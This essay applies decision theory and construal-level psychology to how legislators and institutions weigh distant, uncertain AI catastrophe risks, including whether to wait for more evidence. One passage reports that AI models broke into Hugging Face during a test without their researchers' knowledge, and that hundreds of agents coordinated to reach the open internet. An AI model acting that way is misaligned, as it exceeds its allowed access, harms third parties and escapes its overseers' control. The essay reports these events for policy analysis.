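# How people and institutions decide about distant, uncertain AI risks: gathering evidence and delaying action

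## Psychological distance, evidence and delay: the background

Psychological distance is how far something feels from oneself, here and now. Many of the harms that people fear from advanced AI are distant because they lie in the future and experts disagree about whether they will happen. Legislatures, regulators and AI companies must still decide what to do about them, and one option is to gather more evidence first. Psychologists have studied whether distance makes people want more evidence, and economists have studied when it is worth waiting for, but mostly using card games, consumer choices, climate change or public health. There appear to be no direct experiments on evidence-seeking about AI risk, so applying these findings to AI means extrapolating from other subjects.

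The US Congress faced a decision about an uncertain AI risk in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed. Dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action, but congressional leaders showed little urgency (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). Three months later, several bills and drafts were circulating, with no clear consensus on what a final law should contain (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

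Expert estimates of when AI might cause a catastrophe range from the next few years to never. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel of AI experts about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it does happen, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. The median chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity was far lower, at 0.08% by 2030 if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly, rising to 2% and 10% by 2100. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. The researcher Geoffrey Irving was more pessimistic, and in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most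 Important Questions* (2026) he put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 50%.

Part of this spread comes from differences in the questions. In the study of 272 experts, a loss of $100 billion is enough to count as a catastrophe, even if nobody dies. But experts also disagree when they are asked the same question. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors answered 60–80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought too little is known for any estimate.

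### The four dimensions of distance

The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed the leading theory of psychological distance. Their *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010) distinguishes four ways something can be distant from a person: in time, in space, in social relation, and in likelihood, which they call hypotheticality. *Awareness of climate change's impacts and motivation to adapt are not enough*, a study of Puerto Rican farmers after Hurricane Maria, turns these dimensions into questions about climate change: when it will happen, where, to whom, and whether it will happen at all. The same questions can also be asked about AI risks.

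Most forecasters think an AI catastrophe is far off, though they cannot say how far. Many of the scenarios depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Forecasting Research Institute defines roughly as affordable AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If AGI arrives, the experts' median date for it is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the median date for human-level machine intelligence in surveys of AI researchers fell from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023. Answers also vary substantially with the wording of the question, and no expert has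 a track record of answering it.

An AI catastrophe is distant in likelihood for the median expert and near for Irving. Extinction would by definition happen here and to oneself, so it is as near as possible in space and social relation, even if it does not feel that way. Smaller harms, such as early-career writers being unable to find work, can be socially distant from the senators and others who decide about them.

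A risk can come to feel closer even when its expected date has not changed. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two experiments in which people worked with an AI system to write a personalized simulation of a long-term policy risk. The risks concerned science funding and satellite cybersecurity, so the experiments tested AI as a writing aid and did not directly test fear of AI. In each experiment, the risk felt closer to these participants than to people who read an expert's description of it, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. Policy attitudes shifted clearly for satellites. For science funding, the shift was small, and it was not statistically significant when compared with a control group that wrote about something unrelated. A risk can therefore feel closer without people changing their minds much about policy.

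### Construal level theory

A construal is the way a person pictures something. According to construal level theory, people picture distant things abstractly, through a few essential features, and near things concretely, with their details and circumstances. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love. The day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

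Trope and Liberman (2003), in *Temporal Construal*, explain the difference as a habit. People usually get the details of an event only as it approaches, and they can often postpone a decision until then, so they learn to start with the gist and leave the rest for later. They keep doing this even when they have no reason to, for example when they have the same information about a distant event as a near one and could not reverse either decision.

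This differs from the older idea of time discounting, which holds that people value an outcome less the later it comes. If construal level theory is right, distance can also make an option more attractive when its purpose is more appealing than its practical details. For example, the purpose of helping a stranger is more appealing than the detail of handing over a dollar in the subway late at night.

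People gather evidence to choose well, but gathering it takes time and effort. If psychological distance makes people give more weight to an action's purpose, they should search longer before distant decisions. Yudkin, Pick and colleagues argue along these lines in *Psychological Distance Promotes Exploration in Search of a Global Maximum*, which concerns the choice between a known reward and a search for a better one. Halamish and Liberman (2017), in *How much information to sample before making a decision*, reported that people preferred to draw more cards or marbles when choosing for the distant future or for a friend.

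But the theory also gives a reason to expect that distance makes people want less evidence. Incidental details often make people less confident in a prediction, and an abstract picture leaves those details out. Trope and Liberman therefore suggest that people may be at least as confident about the distant future as about the near one, although they know less about it. Someone who already feels sure has little reason to look further. Time discounting is another reason to expect less interest in evidence, since a harm that counts for less today justifies less effort to study it. The link between distance and abstraction is also in doubt. In a test with 11,775 participants, Calderon and colleagues found that distance had almost no effect on abstraction once they accounted for a flaw in the measure. The claim that distance makes people want more evidence is best treated as a hypothesis.

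The warnings that reached Congress were definite about the outcome but vague about the steps leading to it. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* reports that Coxon admitted on X that specific scenarios are "very difficult to convey". Psychological distance could have made the warnings abstract. It is equally possible that nobody knows the steps, in which case asking for more detail is a sensible response rather than a quirk of psychology.

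### Four responses that look like waiting

When a legislature does not act on a distant risk, people often say that it is "waiting for more evidence". The phrase can mean four things. Legislators may be gathering evidence. They may be applying a higher evidence threshold, requiring a risk to be more probable or better supported before they act. They may be postponing the decision, whether or not anyone gathers evidence in the meantime. Or they may have decided against action. All four occurred in Congress in the autumn of 2026, though not always together.

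Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI, a special panel that could study the subject across the usual committee boundaries. Representative Ted Lieu had privately pitched the same idea to the House Democratic leadership. Lieu was also pushing a bipartisan bill to make developers build a human-activated "kill switch" into every AI system. His wish for more evidence was consistent with wanting a law now, because a committee can study how the switch should work, or what else is needed, while the basic requirement is in force.

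People can require stronger evidence without investigating further themselves. One senior Democrat, who spoke to Solender anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who bring "extreme predictions" usually damage their own credibility. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, took a more principled position in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, saying that scientific claims must be falsifiable, so that someone can prove or disprove them. This raises the bar for the kind of evidence as well as the amount, and leaves those who predict extinction to supply it. The anonymous Democrat did support a select committee, but because it would save staff from having to learn about AI themselves.

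Many Democrats spoke of AI as something to tackle in 2027, if they won a majority. This delay had little to do with evidence. Representative Greg Landsman called the issue "so straightforward" compared with the federal deficit, but he lacked the votes, and the House had only four more days in session before the election. A study that counted only months of inaction would record the same delay for Landsman as for a colleague who was undecided.

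Unless someone announces a decision against action, it can be hard to tell from a delay. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. House Speaker Mike Johnson's position was less clear. He scheduled a vote on a narrow bill about data centers and gave no sign of planning anything broader, so he may have decided against broader action or only postponed the question. He could have shown which by setting a date to return to the subject or saying what evidence would change the decision.

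An experiment in which people draw more cards measures how much evidence they seek, but it does not show how strong the evidence must be before they act, or that they are putting off the choice. Deferral becomes excessive only when people keep waiting after the expected gain from further evidence has fallen below the expected harm from delay.

### Two meanings of delay

In AI policy, "delay" can mean postponing regulation, which lets companies keep training and releasing models, or the opposite, postponing the models' deployment. Calls for Congress to take its time are therefore ambiguous until we know what companies may do in the meantime. Representative Nathaniel Moran asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" and said that AI needs to flourish. Phil Aroneanu, director of the campaign group Irreplaceable, also wants to give Congress time to write good legislation, and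 for that reason wants to halt all frontier AI development.

The rule that applies while evidence is missing determines who bears the consequences. Under the executive order, a developer does not need a license to release a model, so it can release one before anyone has established whether it is dangerous, and the people exposed to the model carry the risk. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would reverse this by imposing a pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. During the pause, developers could not train or modify advanced systems, which the House bill generally defines as those trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, or deploy unreleased ones. Missing evidence or slow hiring at the department would then burden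 developers and everyone who would have benefited from the models. Critics of such controls add that slowing US development could weaken the country's competitiveness. Neither chamber had passed the bill when The Standard described it.

The two kinds of delay also differ in what one can undo afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on June 12, 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that were already public. Such a suspension is possible while a company runs the model on its own computers and controls who may use it. But nobody can recall open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, after release, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment written with guidance from more than 100 experts. Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's general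 problem the "evidence dilemma", since acting early may bring poor measures, while waiting may leave society exposed.

### Which AI risks people have already observed

Some AI risks are no longer distant in any sense. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited documented cases of AI-assisted scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images, though systematic data on how common they were was still scarce. Criminals and state-associated groups were already using AI in cyberattacks. Evidence on other risks came from modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical argument, above all for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause such a loss of control.

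Events soon complicated this judgment. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Other developers then reported similar incidents, according to Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had coordinated with one another to reach the open internet. This was not loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, since OpenAI could still investigate and report what had happened. But unauthorized cyberattacks by AI systems, previously only a prediction, had occurred within six months of the report's publication.

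The use of AI to develop biological weapons is at an earlier stage. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to such weapons, including a request for help with a proposal to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. The same work could serve vaccine development, so even an observed attempt does not establish what the user intended. A mass-casualty attack with an AI-designed pathogen, a lasting loss of control over AI and human extinction have not occurred, and direct evidence of extinction would come too late to be of use.

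## How much evidence is worth gathering before a decision

Anyone who says that Congress has waited too long, or not long enough, needs a way to judge how long it should wait. Decision theory provides one by comparing the value of further evidence with the losses from waiting for it. Statisticians and physicians developed the methods for weapons tests, experiments and medical diagnosis. Applying them to AI requires probabilities and losses that nobody knows well, so the worked example below uses invented numbers and does not estimate any real risk.

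### The action threshold

Suppose a government can take a precautionary measure against a hazard that may not be real. If the hazard is not real, the measure is needless and society loses C. If the hazard is real and the government has not acted, society suffers a harm that the measure would have prevented, and loses H. When p is the probability that the hazard is real, acting has an expected loss of (1 − p)C and doing nothing has an expected loss of pH. The two are equal at

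p* = C / (C + H)

This is the action threshold, above which the government should act. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem*, a lecture from an online economics course, derives the same expression for a choice between two hypotheses.

Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1 (C) and a missed hazard has a loss of 20 (H). The threshold for acting is then a probability of 1/21, or 4.8%. A government that thinks the hazard has a 10% chance of being real should act, because acting has an expected loss of 0.9 and doing nothing has an expected loss of 2. People who want a risk to be more likely than not before anyone acts are assuming, perhaps without noticing, that a false alarm is as bad as the harm itself.

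H includes only the harm that this measure would prevent. A weaker measure with an H of 5 would raise the threshold to 16.7%, and the same government should not adopt it. Two legislators can therefore agree on how dangerous AI is and still have different thresholds for a licensing law, because one of them doubts that licensing would work.

### What a study is worth

The government could also commission a study before deciding. Suppose the study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the hazard is real. There is an 8% chance that the hazard is real and the study detects it, and an 18% chance of a false alarm. After an alarming result, the probability that the hazard is real is therefore 8/26, or 31%, and the government should act. There is a 72% chance that the study correctly finds no hazard, and a 2% chance that the hazard is real and the study misses it. After a reassuring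 result, the probability is 2/74, or 2.7%. This is below the threshold, so the government should not act.

With the study, the government has an 18% chance of a false alarm, which loses it 1 unit, and a 2% chance of missing a hazard, which loses it 20. Its expected loss is 0.18 + 0.40 = 0.58. The expected loss from acting at once is 0.9, so the value of information is 0.32. The study's price and the losses from delay should total no more than that. Even a perfect study would be worth only 0.9, the entire expected loss from acting at once.

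A study that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing here, because the government would act whatever the study found. A reassuring result would lower the probability from 10% to 6.9%, which is still above the threshold. The study would have to be right at least 69% of the time before a reassuring result could change the decision.

Weak evidence can still be worth gathering. Many studies give graded results, and a very strong result may change a decision even if the study is unreliable on average. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that treating a medical test as a plain yes or no understates how often testing is worthwhile. Weak studies can also add up. If 17 independent studies are each right 60% of the time, their majority verdict is right about 80% of the time. But studies of AI risk are often not independent. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI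 Risk*, gives the example of two experts who read the same articles and reach different conclusions. Their answers show how far they agree but add no new evidence.

Doctors face the same choice when they can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two probabilities of disease that separate these options. Testing is worthwhile only between them, because no result would justify treatment below the lower threshold or withholding it above the upper one. For the study that is right 80% of the time, the thresholds are 1.2% and 16.7% if the study costs nothing. Any cost or risk of testing narrows the range.

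It therefore takes less to justify investigating a hazard than acting against it. *Big bang, low bar* makes a similar point about AI. It criticizes the journal *Nature* for dismissing leading scientists' concerns as fearmongering when the bar for taking a possible catastrophe seriously is "properly so low".

Experts' estimates of AI risk can fall on both sides of the testing range. Lohn cites research in which a "concerned" group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 25% and a group of skeptics put it at 0.1%. With C = 1 and H = 20, the concerned group would act and the skeptics would not. Neither would change course after the study, so both could call it pointless. But a ratio of 20 to 1 is far too low for human extinction. If H were 1,000 times C, the skeptics would be right at the action threshold, and their choice would depend on the study's result.

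In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence that would change people's minds about AI extinction. They interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters, turned the answers into 75 questions about future events, and asked eight forecasters how each event would change their estimate for 2100. The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. Learning the answer would resolve about 6% of the uncertainty, and the next best question would resolve less than 4%. Ten popular questions from forecasting platforms would each resolve less than 0.3%. These figures come from a handful of people making rapid judgments. They also measure how much beliefs would change, not how much decisions would improve. Even a small change matters when an estimate is near the threshold for acting, while a large one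 may not matter when the estimate is far from it. Another difficulty is that a government waiting for the most informative evidence would not act until AI had already caused large-scale deaths.

### When to stop sampling

The theory of stopping rules began during the Second World War, when the US Navy compared projectile designs by firing them in pairs. The standard method fixed the number of firings in advance. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that this wasted ammunition, because an experienced officer could often see which design was better long before the end. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* recounts how Friedman and his colleague Allen Wallis could not fully solve the problem and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

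After each observation in Wald's test, investigators accept one hypothesis, accept the other, or make another observation. The choice depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence so far is under one hypothesis than under the other. Wald (1945) explains in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* that investigators choose what risks of a wrong decision they can accept. If α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm and β the acceptable chance of a miss, sampling stops when the ratio rises to (1 − β)/α or falls to β/(1 − α).

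One urn holds 60% red and 40% blue marbles, and another holds 40% red and 60% blue. Someone picks an urn at random and draws marbles from it, putting each one back. Drawing a red marble is 1.5 times as likely from the mostly red urn as from the mostly blue one, and the reverse is true for a blue marble, so one red and one blue cancel out. Only the difference between the number of red and blue draws matters. If one color leads by d draws, the odds are 1.5ᵈ to 1 that the urn is the one with more of that color.

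The ratio must reach 0.95/0.05, or 19, to keep both error rates below 5%. A lead of 7 gives a ratio of about 17 and a lead of 8 gives about 26, so the observer stops when the lead reaches 8. This takes about 37 draws on average and gives a wrong answer 3.8% of the time. An observer who fixed the number of draws in advance would need around 65 to bring the error down to 5%. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer draws on average.

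Keeping both error rates below 1% requires a lead of 12, which takes about 59 draws on average. The first 37 draws reduce the chance of error from 50% to under 4%, and the next 22 lower it by only three more percentage points. In the timed choice task of *The Information Cost–Benefit Trade-Off as a Sampling Problem in Information Search* (2023), accuracy also rose more slowly than sample size, yet almost all participants sampled for too long.

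In Wald's test, the investigator chooses the error rates, but they can instead follow from the costs of mistakes and of sampling. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, assigned costs to both and looked for the best point to stop. In one of QuantEcon's examples, either mistake costs 25 and each draw costs 1.25. The best policy is to keep drawing while the probability of one hypothesis is between 26% and 79%. In simulations, this took fewer than three draws on average and gave the right answer only 80% of the time. A decision-maker can therefore gather the right amount of evidence and still be wrong one time in five. When a draw costs twice as much, it is best to take fewer draws and accept more mistakes.

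*How Much Evidence Should One Collect?*, a philosophical analysis based on Wald's test, concludes that it is best to collect only a little evidence unless the potential loss is very large relative to the cost of collecting more. An AI catastrophe would be such a loss, which is a reason to study the risk at length. But a large potential loss also lowers the probability of catastrophe at which action is justified, so leaving society unprotected requires stronger evidence of safety.

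### When waiting pays

A government that studies a hazard before acting may leave people exposed in the meantime, a risk that drawing from an urn doesn't carry. Suppose, in the worked example, that a real hazard has a chance q of striking during the study, and that any harm it does then adds to later losses. Waiting adds 0.1 × q × 20, or 2q, to the expected loss. The study is worth 0.32, so waiting is worthwhile only if q is below 16%. If the harm can happen only once, as with extinction, the limit is 20%, because an early catastrophe replaces a later one.

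The monthly chance that a hazard strikes determines how long a study can take. If a real hazard has a 1% chance of striking each month, q, the chance that it strikes before the study ends, reaches the 16% limit after about 17 months, so a two-year study is too slow. If the monthly chance starts at 1% but doubles every six months, q reaches that limit in less than ten months.

The risk of waiting for more evidence also depends on what developers do in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of AI development, distinguishes the danger of operating an existing AI model from the danger of advancing to a stronger one. The first builds up every month the model is in use, and the second depends on how far capabilities advance. A pause in development removes only the second. Gathering evidence during a pause is therefore safer than gathering it while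 development continues, but still carries some risk if companies keep operating models that are already dangerous.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan for research on advanced AI, argues for deferring action on some risks until people know more about the capabilities behind them. Precautions based on little evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, and good ones are much easier to design once developers know how a capability will arise. The worry may also turn out to be unfounded. In the terms of the example, q is close to zero and a later study will be more accurate than an early one. Distant decisions often have both features, so it can be rational to want more evidence before making them. The argument depends on safety research moving fast enough for people to see the danger coming. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that the warning may be short.

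*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) takes the opposite view of systems with self-reinforcing effects. By the time regulators have detailed information, intervening may cost more or achieve less, and delay can be orders of magnitude costlier than early action. The argument is about complex systems in general and doesn't establish which AI risks behave this way. If a risk does, q and the eventual harm both grow while the study runs.

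A government can also act first and study afterwards. Suppose the government can lift the measure, its cost builds up evenly over time, and the study takes a tenth of the time the measure would otherwise last. The expected loss is then about 0.65, compared with 0.58 + 2q for studying the hazard without the measure in place, so acting first is better whenever q is above 3.6%. Representative Lieu's position on the kill switch follows this logic. The comparison changes if the measure is irreversible.

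By the same arithmetic, deferring a decision is excessive when the expected harm from delay exceeds the value of the best available plan for gathering evidence. Applying this test requires knowing which finding would change the decision, how likely it is, and when it would arrive. A legislator who cannot name such a finding is not usefully waiting for evidence, but may have other reasons to wait, such as a lack of votes.

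The outcome alone does not show whether someone waited too long. In the example, there is a 2% chance that the hazard is real and the study misses it. In that case, a government that followed the best policy would suffer the full harm and look negligent. Another government might wait for years without reason and suffer no harm because the hazard was never real.

### Discounting

If a government must pay for a measure now to prevent a harm in 20 years, discounting shrinks the harm H but not the cost C, so the action threshold rises. The table below applies several annual discount rates to the worked example, assuming the study is right 80% of the time and finishes soon.

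| Annual discount rate | H as valued today | Action threshold | Best choice without the study | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0 | 4.8% | Act | 0.32 |
| 3% | 11.1 | 8.3% | Act | 0.50 |
| 5% | 7.5 | 11.7% | Do not act | 0.42 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 25.2% | Do not act | 0.06 |

Discounting a distant harm at a moderate rate makes the study more valuable, because it moves the threshold closer to the government's 10% estimate, where the decision is harder and evidence is more useful. Discounting also reduces the weight given to a missed hazard, but the harm becomes too small to be worth much study only at high rates.

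If the government can take the measure shortly before the harm would occur, discounting reduces C and H by nearly the same proportion and the threshold hardly changes. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a gap of two years between the measure and the harm gives a threshold of 5.2%. The threshold depends on the time between paying for protection and needing it. A harm 50 years away is more urgent if it takes 40 years to prepare for, because preparation must start within 10 years. The calculation assumes an answer to the moral question of whether harm to future people should count for less merely because it comes later.

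### Where the probabilities are disputed

The methods so far require a value for p, and experts do not agree on one for AI catastrophe. *Alternative Types of Ambiguity and their Effects on Climate Change Regulation* describes a policymaker who relies on experts, whom it defines as people who know the objective probabilities. Nobody meets that definition for AI catastrophe. Debate does not seem to resolve the disagreement. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) paid specialists and skilled generalist forecasters to share their best arguments over four months, and neither group materially changed the other's views. The prospect of more debate is therefore, on its own, a weak reason to postpone a decision.

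Lohn thinks it is wrong to give a single probability, because it mixes randomness with ignorance. For example, a die might have a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. One side in six is known to have a star, and Lohn calls this figure the Belief. Up to four sides in six could have one, and this is the Plausibility. Someone who considers only the three visible sides would put the probability of rolling a star at one in three.

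Two experts may both put the probability of AI catastrophe at 25%. One may think the evidence is complete and the rest is chance, and the other may have almost no evidence either way. They should make the same choice today, but further study can't help the first expert and could teach the second a great deal. Lohn's approach shows this difference, but its results depend heavily on how one interprets the experts' estimates. If two experts assign 15% and 20% to catastrophe and are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to safety, it falls to 3% or 4%, depending on the method used to combine the estimates. A policymaker would still need a rule for acting on Belief and Plausibility.

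Many people prefer known probabilities to unknown ones, a tendency economists call ambiguity aversion. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example has one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever color wins. No single set of probabilities can explain this, because red and black would both need a less than even chance in the second urn.

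One reply is that this preference is a mistake. A person with no reason to favor either color should treat both as equally likely and be indifferent between the urns. On this view, a government should average the estimates it finds credible and use the result as p.

Others think it reasonable to guard against unknown odds. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that judges each option by its worst expected result across all the probabilities a person considers possible. If p could be anywhere between 0.1% and 25%, the worst expected loss in the worked example is about 1 for acting and 5 for doing nothing, so under this rule the government should act. But if the measure might cost as much as 10, the worst expected loss from acting is almost 10, and the government should do nothing. Ambiguity aversion can therefore support either precaution or inaction, depending on which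 has the smaller worst expected loss.

Critics of the worst-case rule object that it can lead people to avoid free evidence. Such evidence never makes decisions worse on average for someone with a single set of probabilities, but someone with a range of probabilities may prefer not to see an unclear result because it could widen the range. The rule also requires agreement on which possibilities to exclude. Gan models when a regulator can guarantee both a ceiling on monthly risk and a delay of at most 12 months, without assigning a probability to how productive safety research is. In the main scenario, the regulator can guarantee both only if it can rule out research being less than 57% as productive as the model's central estimate.

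Extremely large harms cause a different problem, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If H is a billion times C, the action threshold is about one in a billion, and almost any imagined catastrophe could justify a costly measure. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* recommends establishing a lower limit for the probability and an upper limit for the impact, then checking for other hypotheses with similar or greater expected harm. Even the skeptics' estimate of 0.1% for AI catastrophe is far above one in a billion, so the usual dispute about AI does not depend on such tiny probabilities.

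People can also decide without first agreeing on p. With C = 1 and H = 20, someone who puts p at 10% and someone who puts it at 50% should both act, so finding out who is right would not improve that decision. Their disagreement would matter only if the threshold lay between their estimates.

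## Experiments on distance and information search, and their replication

Distance does not change how much evidence is worth gathering unless it also changes the stakes, the quality of the evidence, or the effort or expense of getting it. Some psychologists have still reported that people want more evidence before distant decisions. None of their experiments concerned AI, and recent large replications have found little support for the theory behind them, construal level theory.

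### The card and marble experiments

The most direct evidence comes from five experiments that Halamish and Liberman report in *How much information to sample before making a decision*. Participants had to choose between two decks of cards or two urns of marbles, and could ask for a sample first. The researchers varied whether the decision was in the near or distant future, or whether participants were deciding for themselves or for a friend. In all five experiments, participants preferred larger samples when the decision was distant or for a friend.

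The abstract gives the direction of the effect but not its size, the number of participants or the price of a draw. The price matters because a larger sample is wasteful only if the extra draws cost more than they are worth. In the earlier urn example, either 60% or 40% of the marbles are red. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person wins $10 for correctly guessing which it is, pays 12 cents for each draw, and must fix the number of draws in advance.

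| Draws | Chance of guessing right | Average winnings after paying for the draws |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | $6.12 |
| 7 | 71% | $6.26 |
| 15 | 79% | $6.07 |

The best number of draws is seven. Someone who takes three draws for a near decision and seven for a distant one handles the distant decision better. Someone who takes seven for the near decision and fifteen for the distant one is right more often about the distant one but ends up with less money after paying for the draws. If draws are free, a larger sample can only help, so stopping early is a mistake. Whether it is sensible or wasteful to gather more evidence for distant decisions therefore depends on how much a draw costs and how many draws people take for near ones.

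Delaying the prize gives people a reason to draw fewer cards. If the $10 arrives ten years later and the person discounts it at 5% a year, it is worth $6.14 today, and the best number of draws falls from seven to three. But people might draw more cards when a decision is delayed or made for a friend, even if they do not think about it more abstractly. A delayed decision usually leaves more time to gather evidence, and people used to this might ask for more cards even in an experiment where the delay gave them no extra time. People deciding for a friend may also feel more responsible for the result or worry about having to explain a bad choice.

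### What kind of information people use

Distance may also affect which evidence people rely on. Ledgerwood, Wakslak and Wang (2010), in *Differential information use for near and distant decisions*, asked 66 students to imagine choosing between two sleeping pills, either the next day or a year later. In the scenario, research had found one pill effective for 85% of people and the other for 70%, but an acquaintance had tried both and only the second had worked for her. Students generally preferred the pill that had worked for the acquaintance, but those choosing for a year later liked it less than those choosing for the next day. An experiment with 48 students and two migraine drugs gave a similar result.

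In the third experiment, 59 students chose between two toasters. One averaged 4.5 stars from 204 customers but had a bad first review, and the other averaged 2.5 stars but had a good first review. Students who imagined buying a toaster in a week would pay $5.73 more for the one with the better average, and those who imagined buying it in a year would pay $10.79 more.

If these results hold, distance improves judgment in one respect, since 204 reviews are better evidence than one. But all the students received the same information, so the experiments did not measure how much evidence they would seek. In the toaster experiment, distance did not affect how much thought and attention students said they gave the choice. The samples were also small, and the main result for the sleeping pills was barely statistically significant.

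AI policy has a similar contrast between a survey of experts and a single incident, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. A legislator planning for the distant future might give more weight to the survey and less to the incident. This would be less clearly an improvement than it was with the sleeping pills, because the figures for the pills summarized what had happened to patients, while surveys about AI catastrophe summarize opinions about something that has never happened.

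"More information" can also mean more options or more detail about each option. Liu, Polman and colleagues (2018), in *Choosing for others and its relation to information search*, found that people search through more options when they choose for someone else. When they had to trade the number of options against detail, people choosing for others favored more options, while those choosing for themselves favored more detail. Halamish and Liberman's participants had only two decks or urns, so a larger sample could only give them more detail. The two findings are compatible, but together they make it hard to predict how someone choosing for others would search when both kinds of search are possible. For example, a legislator might look at many kinds of AI law without studying any of them closely.

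People may also handle information differently for distant decisions once they have it. In *The antecedents and consequences of a beyond-choice view of decision situations*, Halamish, Borovoi and Liberman (2017) asked participants to evaluate decisions relevant to the near or the distant future. A day later, those who had considered distant decisions made more mistakes when remembering which feature belonged to which option. The researchers suggest that people see a distant decision as more than a choice between the options on offer. If so, some of the extra information that people want before a distant decision may not help them choose.

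Yudkin and colleagues tested whether distance also encourages exploration. In their first experiment, players could stay at a "local maximum", a position that gives a higher reward than those around it, or leave to look for the best position overall. Players were more likely to leave when prompted to think about the game from a physically distant perspective. Two more experiments gave similar results for social distance, and a fourth showed a direct link between exploration and whether people were thinking abstractly or concretely. None of the four experiments varied how far in the future the decision was.

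Exploration resembles evidence-seeking because people give something up now to learn something useful. But explorers learn by acting, unlike people who sample cards before they act. A company that releases a new kind of AI model to see how people use it is exploring, and so is a government that tries out an unfamiliar law. If distance makes people more willing to explore, it could lead to earlier releases or earlier regulation, not necessarily to delay.

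### Planned and actual evidence-seeking

People often make up their minds sooner than they expect to. Klein and O'Brien (2018) showed this in *People use less information than they think to make up their minds*, which reports seven studies with more than 2,000 participants. In the first, some participants looked at similar paintings one at a time until they knew whether they liked the style. They then had to view the rest of the 40 paintings anyway, so deciding quickly didn't let them finish early. Other participants predicted how many paintings they would need. They knew what to expect because they had seen small images of all the paintings and one at full size.

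The table below gives the average results of this study and four others.

| Judgment | Predicted need | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one likes a style of painting | 16.3 paintings | 3.5 paintings |
| Whether one likes a vegetable juice | 3.6 cups | 1.5 cups |
| Whether a run of bad results shows, for example, a bad student or a bad neighbor | 5.3 results | 3.5 results |
| Whether one likes a daily email service | 3.4 days | 3.0 days |
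| Whether a job applicant seems a good manager | 3.8 essays | 2.1 essays |

For the job applicants, the prediction came from business students who had to write exactly as many essays as a hiring manager would want to read.

It is reasonable to decide quickly if more evidence would not change the answer. Klein and O'Brien tested this by having participants guess the winners of 20 US Senate elections from photographs of the candidates, earning 10 cents for each correct guess. Some participants could look at each pair for one second for free or give up 20% to 50% of their winnings for a longer look, and 60% of them paid. People got about 15 of the 20 right however long they looked. The purchases reduced average earnings to $1.26, compared with about $1.50 for people whose viewing time the researchers had set. The researchers had deliberately chosen elections in which a quick impression of competence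 was a good guide to the winner, so the study shows that people can overpay for evidence but not that they usually do.

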